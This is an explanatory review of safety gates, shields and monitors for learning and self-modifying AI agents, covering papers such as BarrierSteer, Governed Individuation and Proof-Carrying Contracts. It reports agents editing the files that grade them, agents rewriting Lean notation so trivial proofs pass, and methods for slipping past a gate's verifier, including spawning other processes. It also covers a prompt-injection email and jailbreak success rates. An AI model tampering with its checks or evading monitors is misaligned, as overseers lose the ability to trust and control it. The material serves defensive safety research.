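*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns the budget into a limit on each action. Its Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, then lowers the result in dense or changing traffic. If the predicted cost of a proposed action exceeds this limit, the shield substitutes a fallback action.

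The first theorem states that every executed action stays within the limit. This follows directly from the rule, provided that a fallback action within the limit always exists. The guarantee depends mostly on that assumption, which fails for a car that is already too close to brake in time. The exact safety value is computed over the whole future, so it guarantees a safe fallback, whereas CPSS only assumes one.

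The second theorem guarantees that the total cost stays within the budget if the limits add up to no more than the budget. This condition can easily fail. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, an agent that incurs no cost in light traffic has limits that add up to about 52. The total cost still stays within the budget, because each action uses at most its share of what remains, so the remaining budget never becomes negative. This invariant holds in every episode, not just on average.

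Even so, the limit on one action can become very loose. In the same example, the limit starts at 0.1, but if the first 99 actions use none of the budget, the last one may use all 10. The budget part of the limit can never fall while the fallback works, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as tightening when costs accumulate. An action that uses its full share leaves the share of later actions unchanged, and one that uses less increases it. Only the traffic adjustment makes the shield stricter.

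Tomashevskiy reports that CPSS reduced the average collision rate across four simulated driving tasks from 8.2% to 0.7%. Collisions remain possible because the cost measures closeness to other vehicles, which is only a proxy for crash risk. The comparison agent had no shield, so the result doesn't show whether the adaptive limit improves on a fixed one. The published data also look unreliable. In the merging task, the unshielded agent's collision rates at two traffic settings are 0.1231 and 0.1992, and its minimum distances at those settings are exactly 100 times those numbers, 12.31 and 19.92. Several standard deviations also recur across measures in different units, so the results need checking before anyone relies on them.

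### Barriers inside a language model

Filters can also act on the internal state of a language model. BarrierSteer, from February 2026, uses a *control barrier function*, a function b that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. A controller keeps the rate of change of b above −k × b, where k is a positive constant, without having to compute the whole future. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so b can shrink towards zero but never become negative. The safe set is then forward invariant, as long as some available action always satisfies the condition.

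In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply this to a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for each token (a word or part of a word). They train several small networks to separate hidden states that occur in safe responses from those in unsafe ones, and combine these networks into one barrier. When the barrier value becomes negative during generation, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the condition on b. This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token.

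Suppose the barrier value was 1 at the previous token and would be −1 at the current one, a change of −2. With k = 0.01, the condition requires a change of at least +0.01. BarrierSteer adds the corrected change to the previous state, which gives a value of 1.01 if the barrier is linear in that region. But if the previous value was also −1, the correction only raises it to −0.99. At that rate, halving the violation takes about 69 tokens.

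The theorem guarantees that a state inside the learned set stays there, and that a violation outside it shrinks by a factor of at least e^(−k) at each corrected step. This guarantee assumes that the hidden state changes smoothly and that the difference between two consecutive tokens describes this change well. Language models generate text in discrete jumps, so the assumption may fail when a response changes direction. BarrierSteer intervenes only once the barrier value is negative, whereas a conventional barrier controller acts before the system reaches the boundary.

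The link between the learned set and harmless text is entirely empirical. An automated classifier labels each complete response, and every token in an unsafe response gets the unsafe label, even tokens in harmless sentences. The barrier acts at a single layer, and later layers still determine what the model writes. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the barrier capturing the intended property and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text.

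They trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The known attacks are nine methods that also supplied training data. The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Known attacks, undefended | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
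|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

The reduction for known attacks is large, and the behaviours in the test were new to the barriers. However, the same classifier labelled the training data and judged the results, so the barriers may have learned some of its mistakes. On Gemma, where no known attacks succeeded, more than half of the adaptive attacks still worked, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs.

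Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most four percentage points on any model. Three models largely kept their other abilities, but Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Tran and colleagues nevertheless report that the models kept their other abilities.

The theorem holds for every positive k, but the results depend heavily on which k is used. On Qwen, the adaptive attack succeeded 57% of the time at k = 0.001 and 3% of the time at k = 1. At k = 1, the model also refused 77% of harmless test requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

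## A fixed permission gate around an agent that keeps learning

The filters in the previous section learn part of what they enforce, so their guarantees are only as reliable as the learned safety value. A designer can instead keep the permission gate fixed and let everything behind it learn. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) takes this approach with agents that write code, acquire skills and keep adapting after deployment. Its guarantee needs no convergence theorem and holds even if the agent's learning never settles.

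### What stays frozen

The operator first writes a *seed*, which states what the agent is for, what it must not do, and the most authority it may exercise (its ceiling). A cryptographic hash function turns the seed into a short string, the identity digest. In practice, any change to the seed produces a different digest. The system recomputes the digest at every boot, and anyone can compare it with the one the operator certified. The agent's weights, memory and skills lie outside the seed, so they can change without changing the digest.

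The gate allows or blocks an action based on its effect, not on how the agent describes it. Before a program runs, a verifier lists the kinds of authority it would exercise, such as editing source code, changing a test, reading a secret or rewriting a policy file. The gate allows the program only if the ceiling grants every kind on the list. If the agent labels an edit "update value" but the edit writes to a test file, the verifier lists it as changing a test.

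Actions that are each permitted can be unsafe in combination. An agent may have permission to read a secret and permission to send data over the network, but sending data after reading the secret can leak it. Merging the two lists of effects would not reveal the problem, because the ceiling allows everything on both. The verifier therefore has to add a separate entry for secret data flowing to the network, which the ceiling can exclude. Qin and colleagues prove that if the verifier is right about every basic skill and adds every such interaction, the agent can keep building new skills from old ones without any approved program exceeding the ceiling.

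The agent's learned parts can influence which actions it proposes, but they cannot write to the seed, the gate's code or the store of operator signatures. Qin and colleagues call this rule the write-set discipline. To widen the ceiling, the operator must sign an update, which changes the seed and therefore the digest. The agent can narrow its own permissions without a signature, but exchanging one permission for another counts as widening.

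### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 covers a run with n gate decisions:

P(any executed action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Each term on the right is the probability of one kind of failure at any point in the run:

- **δ_A(n)** is the probability that the verifier understates the effects of some action. This is the false-allow term.
- **δ_impl** is the probability that an action gets around the gate or exploits a fault in its code.
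- **δ_hash** is the probability that someone substitutes a different seed with the same digest, or forges a signature.

To prove the bound, suppose an executed action exceeded the ceiling. If the action never went through a working gate, the failure is counted in δ_impl. If it went through one, the gate compared the verifier's list of effects with a ceiling. If that was the wrong ceiling, someone must have defeated the hash or the signature, because the write-set discipline prevents the learned parts from editing the ceiling. If it was the right ceiling, everything on the verifier's list was within it but the real effects were not, so the verifier understated them. The probability that at least one of these failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent.

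Like most safety proofs, this one uses an invariant: the gate and ceiling at step n are the same as at boot unless the operator has signed a change. The bound covers whole histories of n steps and does not assume stationarity. It holds even if the agent has learned a completely wrong lesson from its past refusals, because that only changes what the agent proposes. The theorem does not show that actions within the ceiling are harmless.

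### The burden on the verifier

Qin and colleagues conclude that a learning agent's safety depends only on the soundness of a fixed verifier and a small trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here, that base is the gate, the store that holds the seed, and the checks on signatures and digests. This helps because engineers can examine a fixed program more thoroughly than a model that changes every day. But they say they have not built a sound verifier for open-ended actions such as arbitrary shell commands. No algorithm can determine the effects of every possible program, so a sound verifier has to reject some harmless programs or restrict what the agent can write.

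They also claim that the remaining problem no longer grows with the agent's competence. That is true only if δ_A(n) covers every sequence of proposals an agent could make. Suppose the verifier misjudges one in a million of the programs an agent currently proposes. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one misjudgement is at most 0.1%. If the agent then learns that programs of the misjudged kind earn more reward, it may propose one at every opportunity, and the chance approaches 100% even though the verifier has not changed.

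A deterministic verifier with even one flaw that the agent can reach therefore has a worst-case δ_A(n) of 1. The theorem is powerful when the verifier has been proved sound, because δ_A(n) is then zero. An error rate measured on past proposals cannot replace that proof, because the agent's proposals change as it learns.

### The verifier under attack

Qin and colleagues tested four versions of the verifier against 32 attacks. The attacks were aimed at four forbidden effects: changing the file used for grading, reading a secret, altering the policy or tampering with the log. For each effect, the researchers used eight methods, from a plain write to several ways of hiding which file a program would open. All 32 attacks would have succeeded without a gate.

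| Verifier | What it examines | False-allow rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | the action's name and stated intent | 0.75 |
| Text filter | forbidden text in the action | 0.50 |
| Static monitor | the file that the stated path leads to | 0.25 |
| Dynamic monitor | the file the program actually opens | 0.00 |

These rates are shares of attack methods that worked, so they are not estimates of δ_A(n). The static monitor missed two of the eight methods for every forbidden effect. An agent that discovered either method could use it every time.

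The zero for the dynamic monitor is also based on little data. The results were the same for all four effects, so the test amounts to eight trials. Even if those eight methods were a random sample of all possible ones, as many as 31% of all methods could beat the monitor (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The sample was not random, because the suite included methods that had defeated the static monitor before the dynamic one existed. The dynamic monitor may therefore do worse against methods its designers had not seen.

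The dynamic monitor tracks files opened within the agent's own process. Qin and colleagues note that covering other processes and native code would need operating-system-level tracing. Without it, an action that starts another process could escape the gate, which would violate complete mediation, the condition that every action passes through the gate. The monitor also checks a program's effects one at a time as it runs, so it can stop a program partway and leave the effects it already permitted in place. None of the 32 attacks combined permitted actions into a forbidden one, so the suite did not test the theorem about combined skills.

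In a separate experiment, two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, tried to repair faulty code until a check passed. Under pressure to pass, agents without the gate tried to change the file that graded them in 27% (Mistral) and 31% (Qwen) of runs, and in all 12 runs on each model's hardest task. With the gate, no forbidden effect occurred in any run. Qin and colleagues say this zero follows from the design and is not an estimate. That is reasonable for direct edits to a protected file, which the monitor is built to recognise.

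The gate did not make the agents less capable in these tests. On one task, Qwen found the proper repair in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model found a proper repair in any run, with or without the gate.

### Teaching limits and fingerprinting behaviour

An external gate would be less necessary if an agent could learn its limits reliably, or if an operator could detect changes in the agent by testing it. The companion paper, *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of both ideas.

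To test teaching, the researchers recorded which actions the gate had refused and asked the model to write one general rule from those records. They then gave the model new decisions in which the forbidden options had names the model had never seen. As a control, they shuffled the reasons among the refusals before the model wrote its rule. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model proposed a forbidden action, as reported in *Governed Individuation*.

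| Model | No rule | Rule from real records | Rule from scrambled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 26% | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 43% | 28% |

The scrambled records worked at least as well as the real ones, which suggests that the models had learned to be cautious rather than to follow the operator's rule. Each model was tested on only seven held-out tasks, and none of the improvements from the real rule was statistically significant.

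Another test added permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones, such as reading a public configuration file instead of a production secret. With the learned rule, Mistral's violations fell from 86% to 11%, but it also declined 26% of the permitted actions. Given a general instruction to be careful, it declined none of them. Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no mistakes of either kind with or without a rule, so their good behaviour came from training that the operator did not write and could not audit.

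However, when the researchers repeated the first test with software decisions, the real rule reduced Mistral's violations from 14% to zero, while the scrambled rule left them at 14%. Whether a rule transfers may therefore depend on the model and the task. Qin and colleagues have a stronger argument that does not depend on these scores, which is that good behaviour is evidence about what an agent has done so far, but an operator also needs to know what the agent is able to do.

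Fingerprinting is meant to reveal whether a supplier has replaced the model behind an agent. The researchers gave 24 multiple-choice questions about following limits to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and recorded the letters they chose. Both models gave the preferred answer to every question in three repetitions, so the test could not distinguish them.

This test was especially weak because the preferred answer was always option A, so a program that printed "A" 24 times would have had the same fingerprint. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a better set of questions might distinguish the two models. But any fixed set covers only some of a model's behaviour, and a supplier who learned the questions could prepare a replacement to pass. Qin and colleagues still recommend such tests to warn of unexpected change, but not to prove which model is running.

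### Approval tests and error budgets

An operator will eventually need to change the gate, perhaps because the ceiling blocks useful work or the verifier has a known flaw. A signature shows who approved the change but not whether it was a good one. Qin and colleagues list this as an open problem, since the operator may have written the original limits badly and people who must sign too often may stop reading what they sign. Claude Code's users did the same with its approval requests. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter form of approval for routine changes within a range agreed in advance.

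A statistical test can give the operator better evidence. *Seldonian algorithms* build such a test into learning. The user sets a limit on a harmful outcome and the largest acceptable probability, say 5%, of approving a version that exceeds the limit. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't give enough confidence that the candidate meets the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old version stays in place. The guarantee applies to the decision to deploy, so it holds whether or not the learning rule converged.

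A 5% chance of error is tolerable for one update but not for a long series. If 20 bad updates are tested independently and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the total by allowing a smaller error at each test. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test against the current version. One of their schedules gives test k an allowed error of

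α_k = 6δ/(π²k²)

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so these error probabilities add up to exactly δ over an unlimited series of tests. With δ = 5%, the first test may err with probability 3.0%, the second with 0.76% and the twentieth with 0.0076%. In the example above, the chance that any of the 20 bad updates passes is now below 4.9%.

Their theorem says that the probability of *ever* accepting an update that fails to improve the system is at most δ. The proof adds up the allowed errors, as in the bound for the permission gate, so the updates need not be independent and can depend on earlier results. The theorem requires the following:

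- The test must have an error of at most α_k given everything that happened before it. New data collected after the candidate is fixed can satisfy this, but reusing the data that selected the candidate generally cannot.
- Every test counts towards the budget, including failed and interrupted ones. Otherwise an agent could keep retrying until it got lucky.
- The system must install exactly the version it tested.
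- The candidate cannot change the test, the test data or the record of the remaining budget.

The last requirement is the same as the write-set discipline. It also means that a gate cannot use its own test to authorise a new one. Wu and colleagues state that changing the evaluation needs a separate argument for its validity, so an operator who replaces the verifier needs evidence other than the old test, such as a proof of soundness.

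The guarantee also covers only the measured objective. If the score is accuracy, a version that the theorem guarantees is more accurate may still be more dangerous, so a safety test would have to measure harm.

Smaller allowed errors require more data, though less than one might expect. Suppose an update improves the score by 5 percentage points, and the operator wants a 90% chance of approving it. The formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple test then requires these sample sizes:

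| Test number | Allowed error | Paired examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9,200 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 16,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003% | 25,800 |

Each example compares the candidate with the current version. The number of examples needed depends much more on the size of the improvement than on where the test falls in the sequence. For an improvement of 1 point instead of 5, every test needs 25 times as many examples, so even the first needs about 230,000.

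Looser selection uses fewer resources but makes many more mistakes. Wu and colleagues simulated a system that repeatedly adjusted a numerical method for computing integrals. When it adopted any candidate that looked better on eight test problems, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, each lasting 40 rounds.

### The measured cost of a gate

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of an approval gate in a simulated robot system. Two robot arms had to put a peg into a hole, and the system retrained its control modules 13 times in each run. After each round, the gate tested the retrained candidate and the current version on 30 new attempts each. It accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's.

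To create bad updates, the researchers added random noise to the modules at three points in each of four runs. The gate stopped all 12. They point out that this was nearly guaranteed, because they had chosen enough noise to make the bad versions lose well over 10% of their reward (the measured losses were 16% to 36%). Without the gate, the bad versions reduced reward by 14.5% on average, and in 11 of the 12 cases the system recovered after about one more round of training.

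The gate rejected 22.5% of candidates without added noise. The rate was zero in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a candidate worse than the current version. The gate also needed 60 extra attempts per round.

The researchers also tried rollback, which installs every candidate and restores the old version if the reward drops by more than 15%. It caught 9 of the 12 bad updates, and all three misses came from the same run. In further tests with less noise, it caught none of the updates that lowered the reward by less than 15%, because the rule permits losses of that size. Rollback also lets a bad version act before anyone detects it, so it is useful only when the harm is reversible.

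A gate that tolerates small losses can let reward decline over many updates even if it makes no errors. Ten updates that each lose 9% of the current reward would all be within the 10% limit, but together they would leave only 39% of the original reward. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on updating medical prediction models studied this problem as "bio-creep". Requiring each update to strictly improve the reward prevents it, as does comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version.

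The robot study also tested a gate on individual actions, and the results show that a count of prevented violations can be misleading. In a test with deliberately unsafe commands, the gate removed 98% to 100% of violations on five of six tasks. It did so mainly by replacing the robot's whole action with zeros, on 75% to 100% of steps across the six tasks, because a forbidden zone was in the middle of the workspace. No task succeeded with the gate on, but only one had any successes without it (2% of attempts), so the discarded actions are better evidence of the problem than the success rates. The bound in Theorem 1 would also hold for a gate that refused everything, so a safety guarantee has to come with a measure of how much useful work remains possible.

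### Limits on gates for self-modifying systems

An agent may propose changes to itself without end. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that one kind of gate cannot keep approving good changes to such an agent while keeping the total risk small. This kind of gate computes features of each proposed change to the system's parameters and uses them to accept or reject the change. Let d_n be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th change if that change is unsafe, and a_n the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the d_n to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of the a_n to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

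The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap. Any group of feature values that has some chance of coming from a safe change must also have some chance of coming from an unsafe one, and a mathematical measure of how strongly the features favour "safe" must be finite. The features must also keep the same distributions over time. Under these conditions, a standard inequality (Hölder's) gives

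a_n ≤ C × d_n^β

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. If the risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p, for some p above 1, and the measure of overlap is finite at a high enough order, it is possible to choose β so that pβ is also above 1. The a_n then have a finite sum, so the expected number of good changes that the gate ever accepts is finite.

For example, suppose the features amount to a single score that follows one bell curve for safe changes and another for unsafe ones, with averages one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 5% of unsafe changes can accept at most 26% of safe ones. If it may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most 0.009% of safe ones. Over a million proposals, that is no more than about 87 safe changes, even if every proposal is safe. The budget 6δ/(π²k²) shrinks like 1/k², so the theorem also covers it. With that budget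 and δ = 5%, the gate would accept an average of about 0.5 safe changes over its lifetime.

The approval tests in the previous example avoid this limit by using more evidence for later updates. Testing four times as many examples doubles the distance between the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. As the sample grows, the overlap shrinks, and no single constant C works for every test. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions only if the measure of overlap stays bounded, which growing samples prevent. The limit therefore applies to a gate that examines every change equally closely.

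Scrivens argues that combining many classifiers doesn't help, because the combination is still a rule that accepts or rejects changes based on the same features. A system with a finite life still faces the limit of 87 in the example. Scrivens also lists cases the theorem doesn't cover, including features that separate safe from unsafe changes perfectly, parameters restricted to a discrete set, and some risk budgets that shrink very slowly. A classifier may be good enough for a deployment of up to about 100 changes.

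The paper instead proposes a verifier that approves only changes close to a version already known to be safe. Suppose that version stays a distance m from any failure, and a bound L limits how much behaviour can change for each unit of change in the parameters. Every version whose parameters are within m/L of the safe version's is then also safe. The verifier accepts changes within that distance and rejects all others, so it never accepts an unsafe change but still accepts some safe ones.

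Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification, but the theorem doesn't support such a sharp division. The ball verifier also accepts or rejects changes based on a feature, their distance from the safe version. It escapes the limit because no unsafe change lies inside the ball, so the overlap assumption fails for that feature. The gate for directory deletions improved in the same way once it could check for a backup.

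The ball can also be very small. For four model sizes, Scrivens calculates that between 2.3 and 11.6 training steps fit inside it, with the fewest for the largest model. A test on the language model GPT-2 used a much less conservative value of L, estimated from random changes, so its guarantee depends on that estimate. The only criterion for safety was that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it.

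To go further, a system can verify a new version near the edge of the ball and draw another ball around it. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports that a chain of balls increased the distance covered by a factor of 234 on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, though the safety check for that model used only ten prompts. The same paper reports that none of the 18 classifiers tested met both of Scrivens's conditions, and it describes chained verification as allowing unbounded safe improvement. But it also predicts that the safety margin will shrink towards zero when the optimiser pushes towards the limits. The radius m/L would then shrink too, and the verifier would reject almost every change of ordinary size.

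Self-modification can also stop an agent from learning reliably. Normally, a model that does well on enough training data will also do well on new data from the same source. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that this guarantee still holds after self-modification, for every possible data source, only with a fixed cap on the capacity of all the models the agent could turn itself into. Capacity here means roughly how many different patterns a model can fit. The paper proposes a gate that requires both a clear gain on validation data and a model below the cap. Testing a single fixed candidate on new data needs no such cap, because the sample sizes in the table above do not depend on the candidate's size or complexity.

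## When obeying a contract makes the world safe

The permission gate in *Governed Individuation* limits which kinds of action an agent can take, but an agent with permission to make payments can still spend too much. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) instead start from the result that people want to protect, such as staying within a budget, and require the agent to prove before each action that this result will still hold. One of their theorems guarantees that the system's records always comply with the contract. Another states what else must be true for that compliance to protect real money.

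### The contract and its proofs

In the main example, a family's software agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets conditions that must hold at every instant. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The contract also lists the tools the agent may use and the information it may see.

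These conditions apply to the *state*, a record of everything relevant to the contract, such as bookings, payments and messages. Each tool comes with a model, which must list every state that could occur while the tool runs, including states caused by outside events, such as a hotel cancelling a room. The model may also list states that never occur.

A program called the Airlock runs the agent in a sandbox and keeps the passport and payment credentials out of its reach. It handles each tool call as follows:

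1. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and supplies a proof in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check.
2. The Airlock forms the statement that the agent has to prove, called the obligation. It covers every state that satisfies the contract and matches what the agent can see. From each such state, the tool's model must list at least one outcome, and every listed outcome must satisfy the contract.
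3. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the tool. If not, nothing runs and the agent gets an error message.

A model must list at least one outcome for each call, because "every outcome satisfies the contract" would be trivially true of a call with none.

The state can change while the agent is writing its proof, so between calls the Airlock runs a control step, which waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent chooses how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof expires after that number.

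For a payment, the obligation is simple arithmetic. If the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to commit another 500, it must prove that 1,400 is at most 2,000. Elsewhere in the example, an attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the passport to a new address. The Airlock does not detect the attack, but the address is not the consulate's, so the obligation is false and no valid proof exists.

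A fixed rule could also protect the budget. A limit of 600 euros per night would keep three nights under 2,000, but it would reject a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule based on the same models and view permits only calls whose obligations are true. Proof checking can therefore permit everything such a rule would, as long as the agent finds the proofs. The researchers have not measured how often agents can find them in time.

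### The compliance theorem

Theorem 1 states that the contract's conditions hold at every instant from its start until it closes, including while a tool is running. This is true for any requests and any attempted proofs, under four assumptions:

- **Sound checking:** the proof checker accepts only true statements.
- **Coverage:** each tool's model includes every state that can occur when the tool runs.
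- **Initialization and control:** the control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies it, and never breaks it afterwards.
- **Execution integrity:** the Airlock follows its published procedure, and in particular runs exactly the call whose obligation it checked.

The theorem's proof treats the contract's conditions as an invariant. The contract starts in a state that satisfies them. Each later operation is either a control step, which preserves them by assumption, or a tool call with an accepted proof. That accepted proof shows that every state in the tool's model satisfies the contract, and coverage extends this to every state that actually occurs. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the theorem still holds as the agent keeps learning.

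### From the record to the world

The theorem concerns the record, which can differ from what happens. Suppose the Airlock recorded spending only when receipts arrived. The agent could send three 900-euro payment instructions before the first receipt arrived. The record would show no spending and comply with the contract, but merchants could already charge 2,700 euros.

Ciliberto and colleagues relate this gap to a distinction that the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave drew in the 1990s. A *specification* describes behaviour that engineers can build a machine to meet, while a *requirement* describes what people want to be true in the world around it. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if certain facts about that world hold. Here, the specification is that recorded commitments stay within 2,000 euros, and the requirement is that actual charges do. The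 fact needed to connect them is that charges never exceed recorded commitments.

Two further assumptions, together with the first four, are enough to prove that the world is safe at every instant until the contract closes. *Fidelity* means that the record describes the world correctly when the contract starts, and that every later operation keeps it correct. *Adequacy* means that whenever a correct record satisfies the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties have defined.

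To achieve fidelity for payments, the Airlock keeps a ledger. Before it asks the payment provider to issue an instruction, it records the recipient and a spending limit, and it never removes or lowers an entry. For each instruction, this gives

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ limit recorded

Summed over all instructions, the charges are at most the ledger total, which is at most 2,000 euros by the compliance theorem. The first inequality depends on the provider enforcing its limits. The second depends on the Airlock recording each payment before issuing it, and on nobody else being able to issue instructions. The bound also covers charges that arrive after the contract closes, because their limits are already in the ledger.

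### Complete mediation as something to prove

An agent with its own copy of the payment credentials could pay a merchant directly, and the ledger would miss that charge. Complete mediation, which the permission gate also needed, rules this out. Ciliberto and colleagues state this old computer security principle in a form that a developer can try to prove for a particular system.

The paper calls this assumption *isolation*, and an appendix breaks it into two conditions. First, nothing the agent does on its own changes the world, the record or the inner workings of a running tool. Second, how these three change during a call depends only on their current values and the input fixed at the start. If both hold, removing the agent's own steps from any run leaves a run that reaches the same world and record. A developer can then establish coverage and fidelity with no agent present, and the results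 apply to every agent.

Without isolation, the tool models would have to include everything the agent might do directly. If the agent could overspend during every call, no payment would have a valid proof. The control step would fail too, since the agent could overspend while that step ran.

We still have to assume that a real sandbox isolates the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend a container or virtual machine with no network connection except, if the contract allows it, to the company that runs the agent's language model. That company receives everything the agent sends it, even if the Airlock checks every tool call, so a contract that protects confidential information has to count the company as a recipient.

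### Breaking each assumption

Suppose the ledger shows 1,500 euros committed out of 2,000. The table gives one way each assumption could fail, with the others unchanged where possible.

| Assumption | Failure | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts a false proof for a payment of 600 | Charges stay within the ledger total, now 2,100 |
| Coverage | After a timeout, the payment tool records and issues a payment of 300 twice | Charges stay within the ledger total, now 2,100 |
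| Initialization and control | The control step makes a payment of 600 to renew a service | Charges stay within the ledger total, now 2,100 |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock checks a proof for 60 and then pays 600 | Charges stay within the ledger total, now 2,100 |
| Fidelity | The provider adds fees of up to 10% above each limit | The ledger stays within 2,000, but charges can reach 2,200 |
| Adequacy | The family wants the whole trip to cost under 2,000, but hotels collect a local tax in cash | The ledger and the charges to the account stay within 2,000 |
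| Isolation | The agent has the credentials and pays merchants directly | The ledger stays within 2,000, but charges have no limit |

The compliance theorem still holds under the last three failures, provided the agent cannot alter the ledger. The first four failures remove its guarantee. The remaining assurance in those rows comes from the ledger and the provider's limits and covers only the payments made so far.

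A first breach can also allow further ones, because the obligation covers only states that satisfy the contract. Once the agent's view shows 2,100 euros committed, no such state matches the view, so the obligation is trivially true for every further payment and the Airlock would accept a proof for each. The control step runs after every call, so it can prevent this by ending the contract whenever the ledger exceeds the budget. The published design permits that rule but does not require it.

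Execution integrity can fail even if the checker is sound. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where agents changed the notation in a Lean submission system, so the checker verified a trivial statement instead of the intended one. The Airlock can prevent this by building the obligation from the contract's definitions, without using any text from the agent.

If the provider's tolerance is known, the Airlock can solve the fee problem by adding it to every recorded limit. With a 10% tolerance, nights limited to 900 and 500 euros would count as 990 and 550. That leaves 460 euros for the third night including its own tolerance, so its limit could be at most 418 euros instead of 600.

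### Who answers for what remains

Before signing, the parties would record how they deal with each remaining assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish four ways: proving it, having a named party take responsibility for it, reducing the risk by testing or monitoring, and knowingly accepting the risk.

The developer of the payment tool could prove that the tool records each instruction before issuing it. The Airlock's operator would be responsible for the sandbox and the credentials, and the payment provider for its charging limits. The family and the agency might accept the risk that their contract omits something they care about. If the provider exceeded its limits, a deposit or insurance could compensate the family. The overspending would still have happened, so a promise of compensation cannot replace evidence that the provider respects its limits.

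Some conditions depend on a learned governance component. In the travel contract, a fixed language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the parties agree to treat its answer as the truth. The Airlock keeps the first rating for each combination of hotel and evidence, so the agent cannot keep asking for a better one. This matters if the ratings vary. If a poor hotel had a 30% chance of scoring at least 7 on each attempt, it would have an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

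Even so, the theorem guarantees only that each booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating, and that proof checking cannot detect this.

### Five assumptions behind an audit

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, face the same problem in a system that checks the identity of applicants for consumer credit. US law requires lenders to state accurately why they refused someone, so an auditor must be able to reconstruct each decision. They propose a gate that examines the log of a case after the agents reach a decision but before the system saves that decision.

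The gate tests five conditions. Every event must carry the case's identifier, every tool call must be within the agent's permissions, and every policy used must be approved and in force. Data sent to a language model must contain no personal information, and the log must contain enough information to reconstruct the reasons for the decision. Theorem 1 states that the gate returns "COMPLETE" if and only if all five conditions hold. Otherwise the case goes to a person. The proof is short because the gate's program tests much the same conditions that define compliance.

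The theorem depends on five assumptions, and the gate can certify a non-compliant case if any of them fails:

1. **Every tool call and model query goes through the controls.** If a script calls a tool directly, the log contains no trace of it and can still look complete. Guda and colleagues consider this the main way the guarantee fails in practice.
2. **The log records everything the conditions test.** If it has no field for the permission an agent used, for example, a check on permissions may pass because it has nothing to examine.
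3. **The oracles are correct.** An oracle here is any source whose answers the gate accepts without checking, such as the list of permissions, the status of a policy or the classifier that detects personal information.
4. **The software that removes personal information runs where the law allows.** If it runs abroad, the data have crossed the border before the software removes anything.
5. **Nobody can delete or rewrite log entries.** Otherwise the gate may examine a history that never happened.

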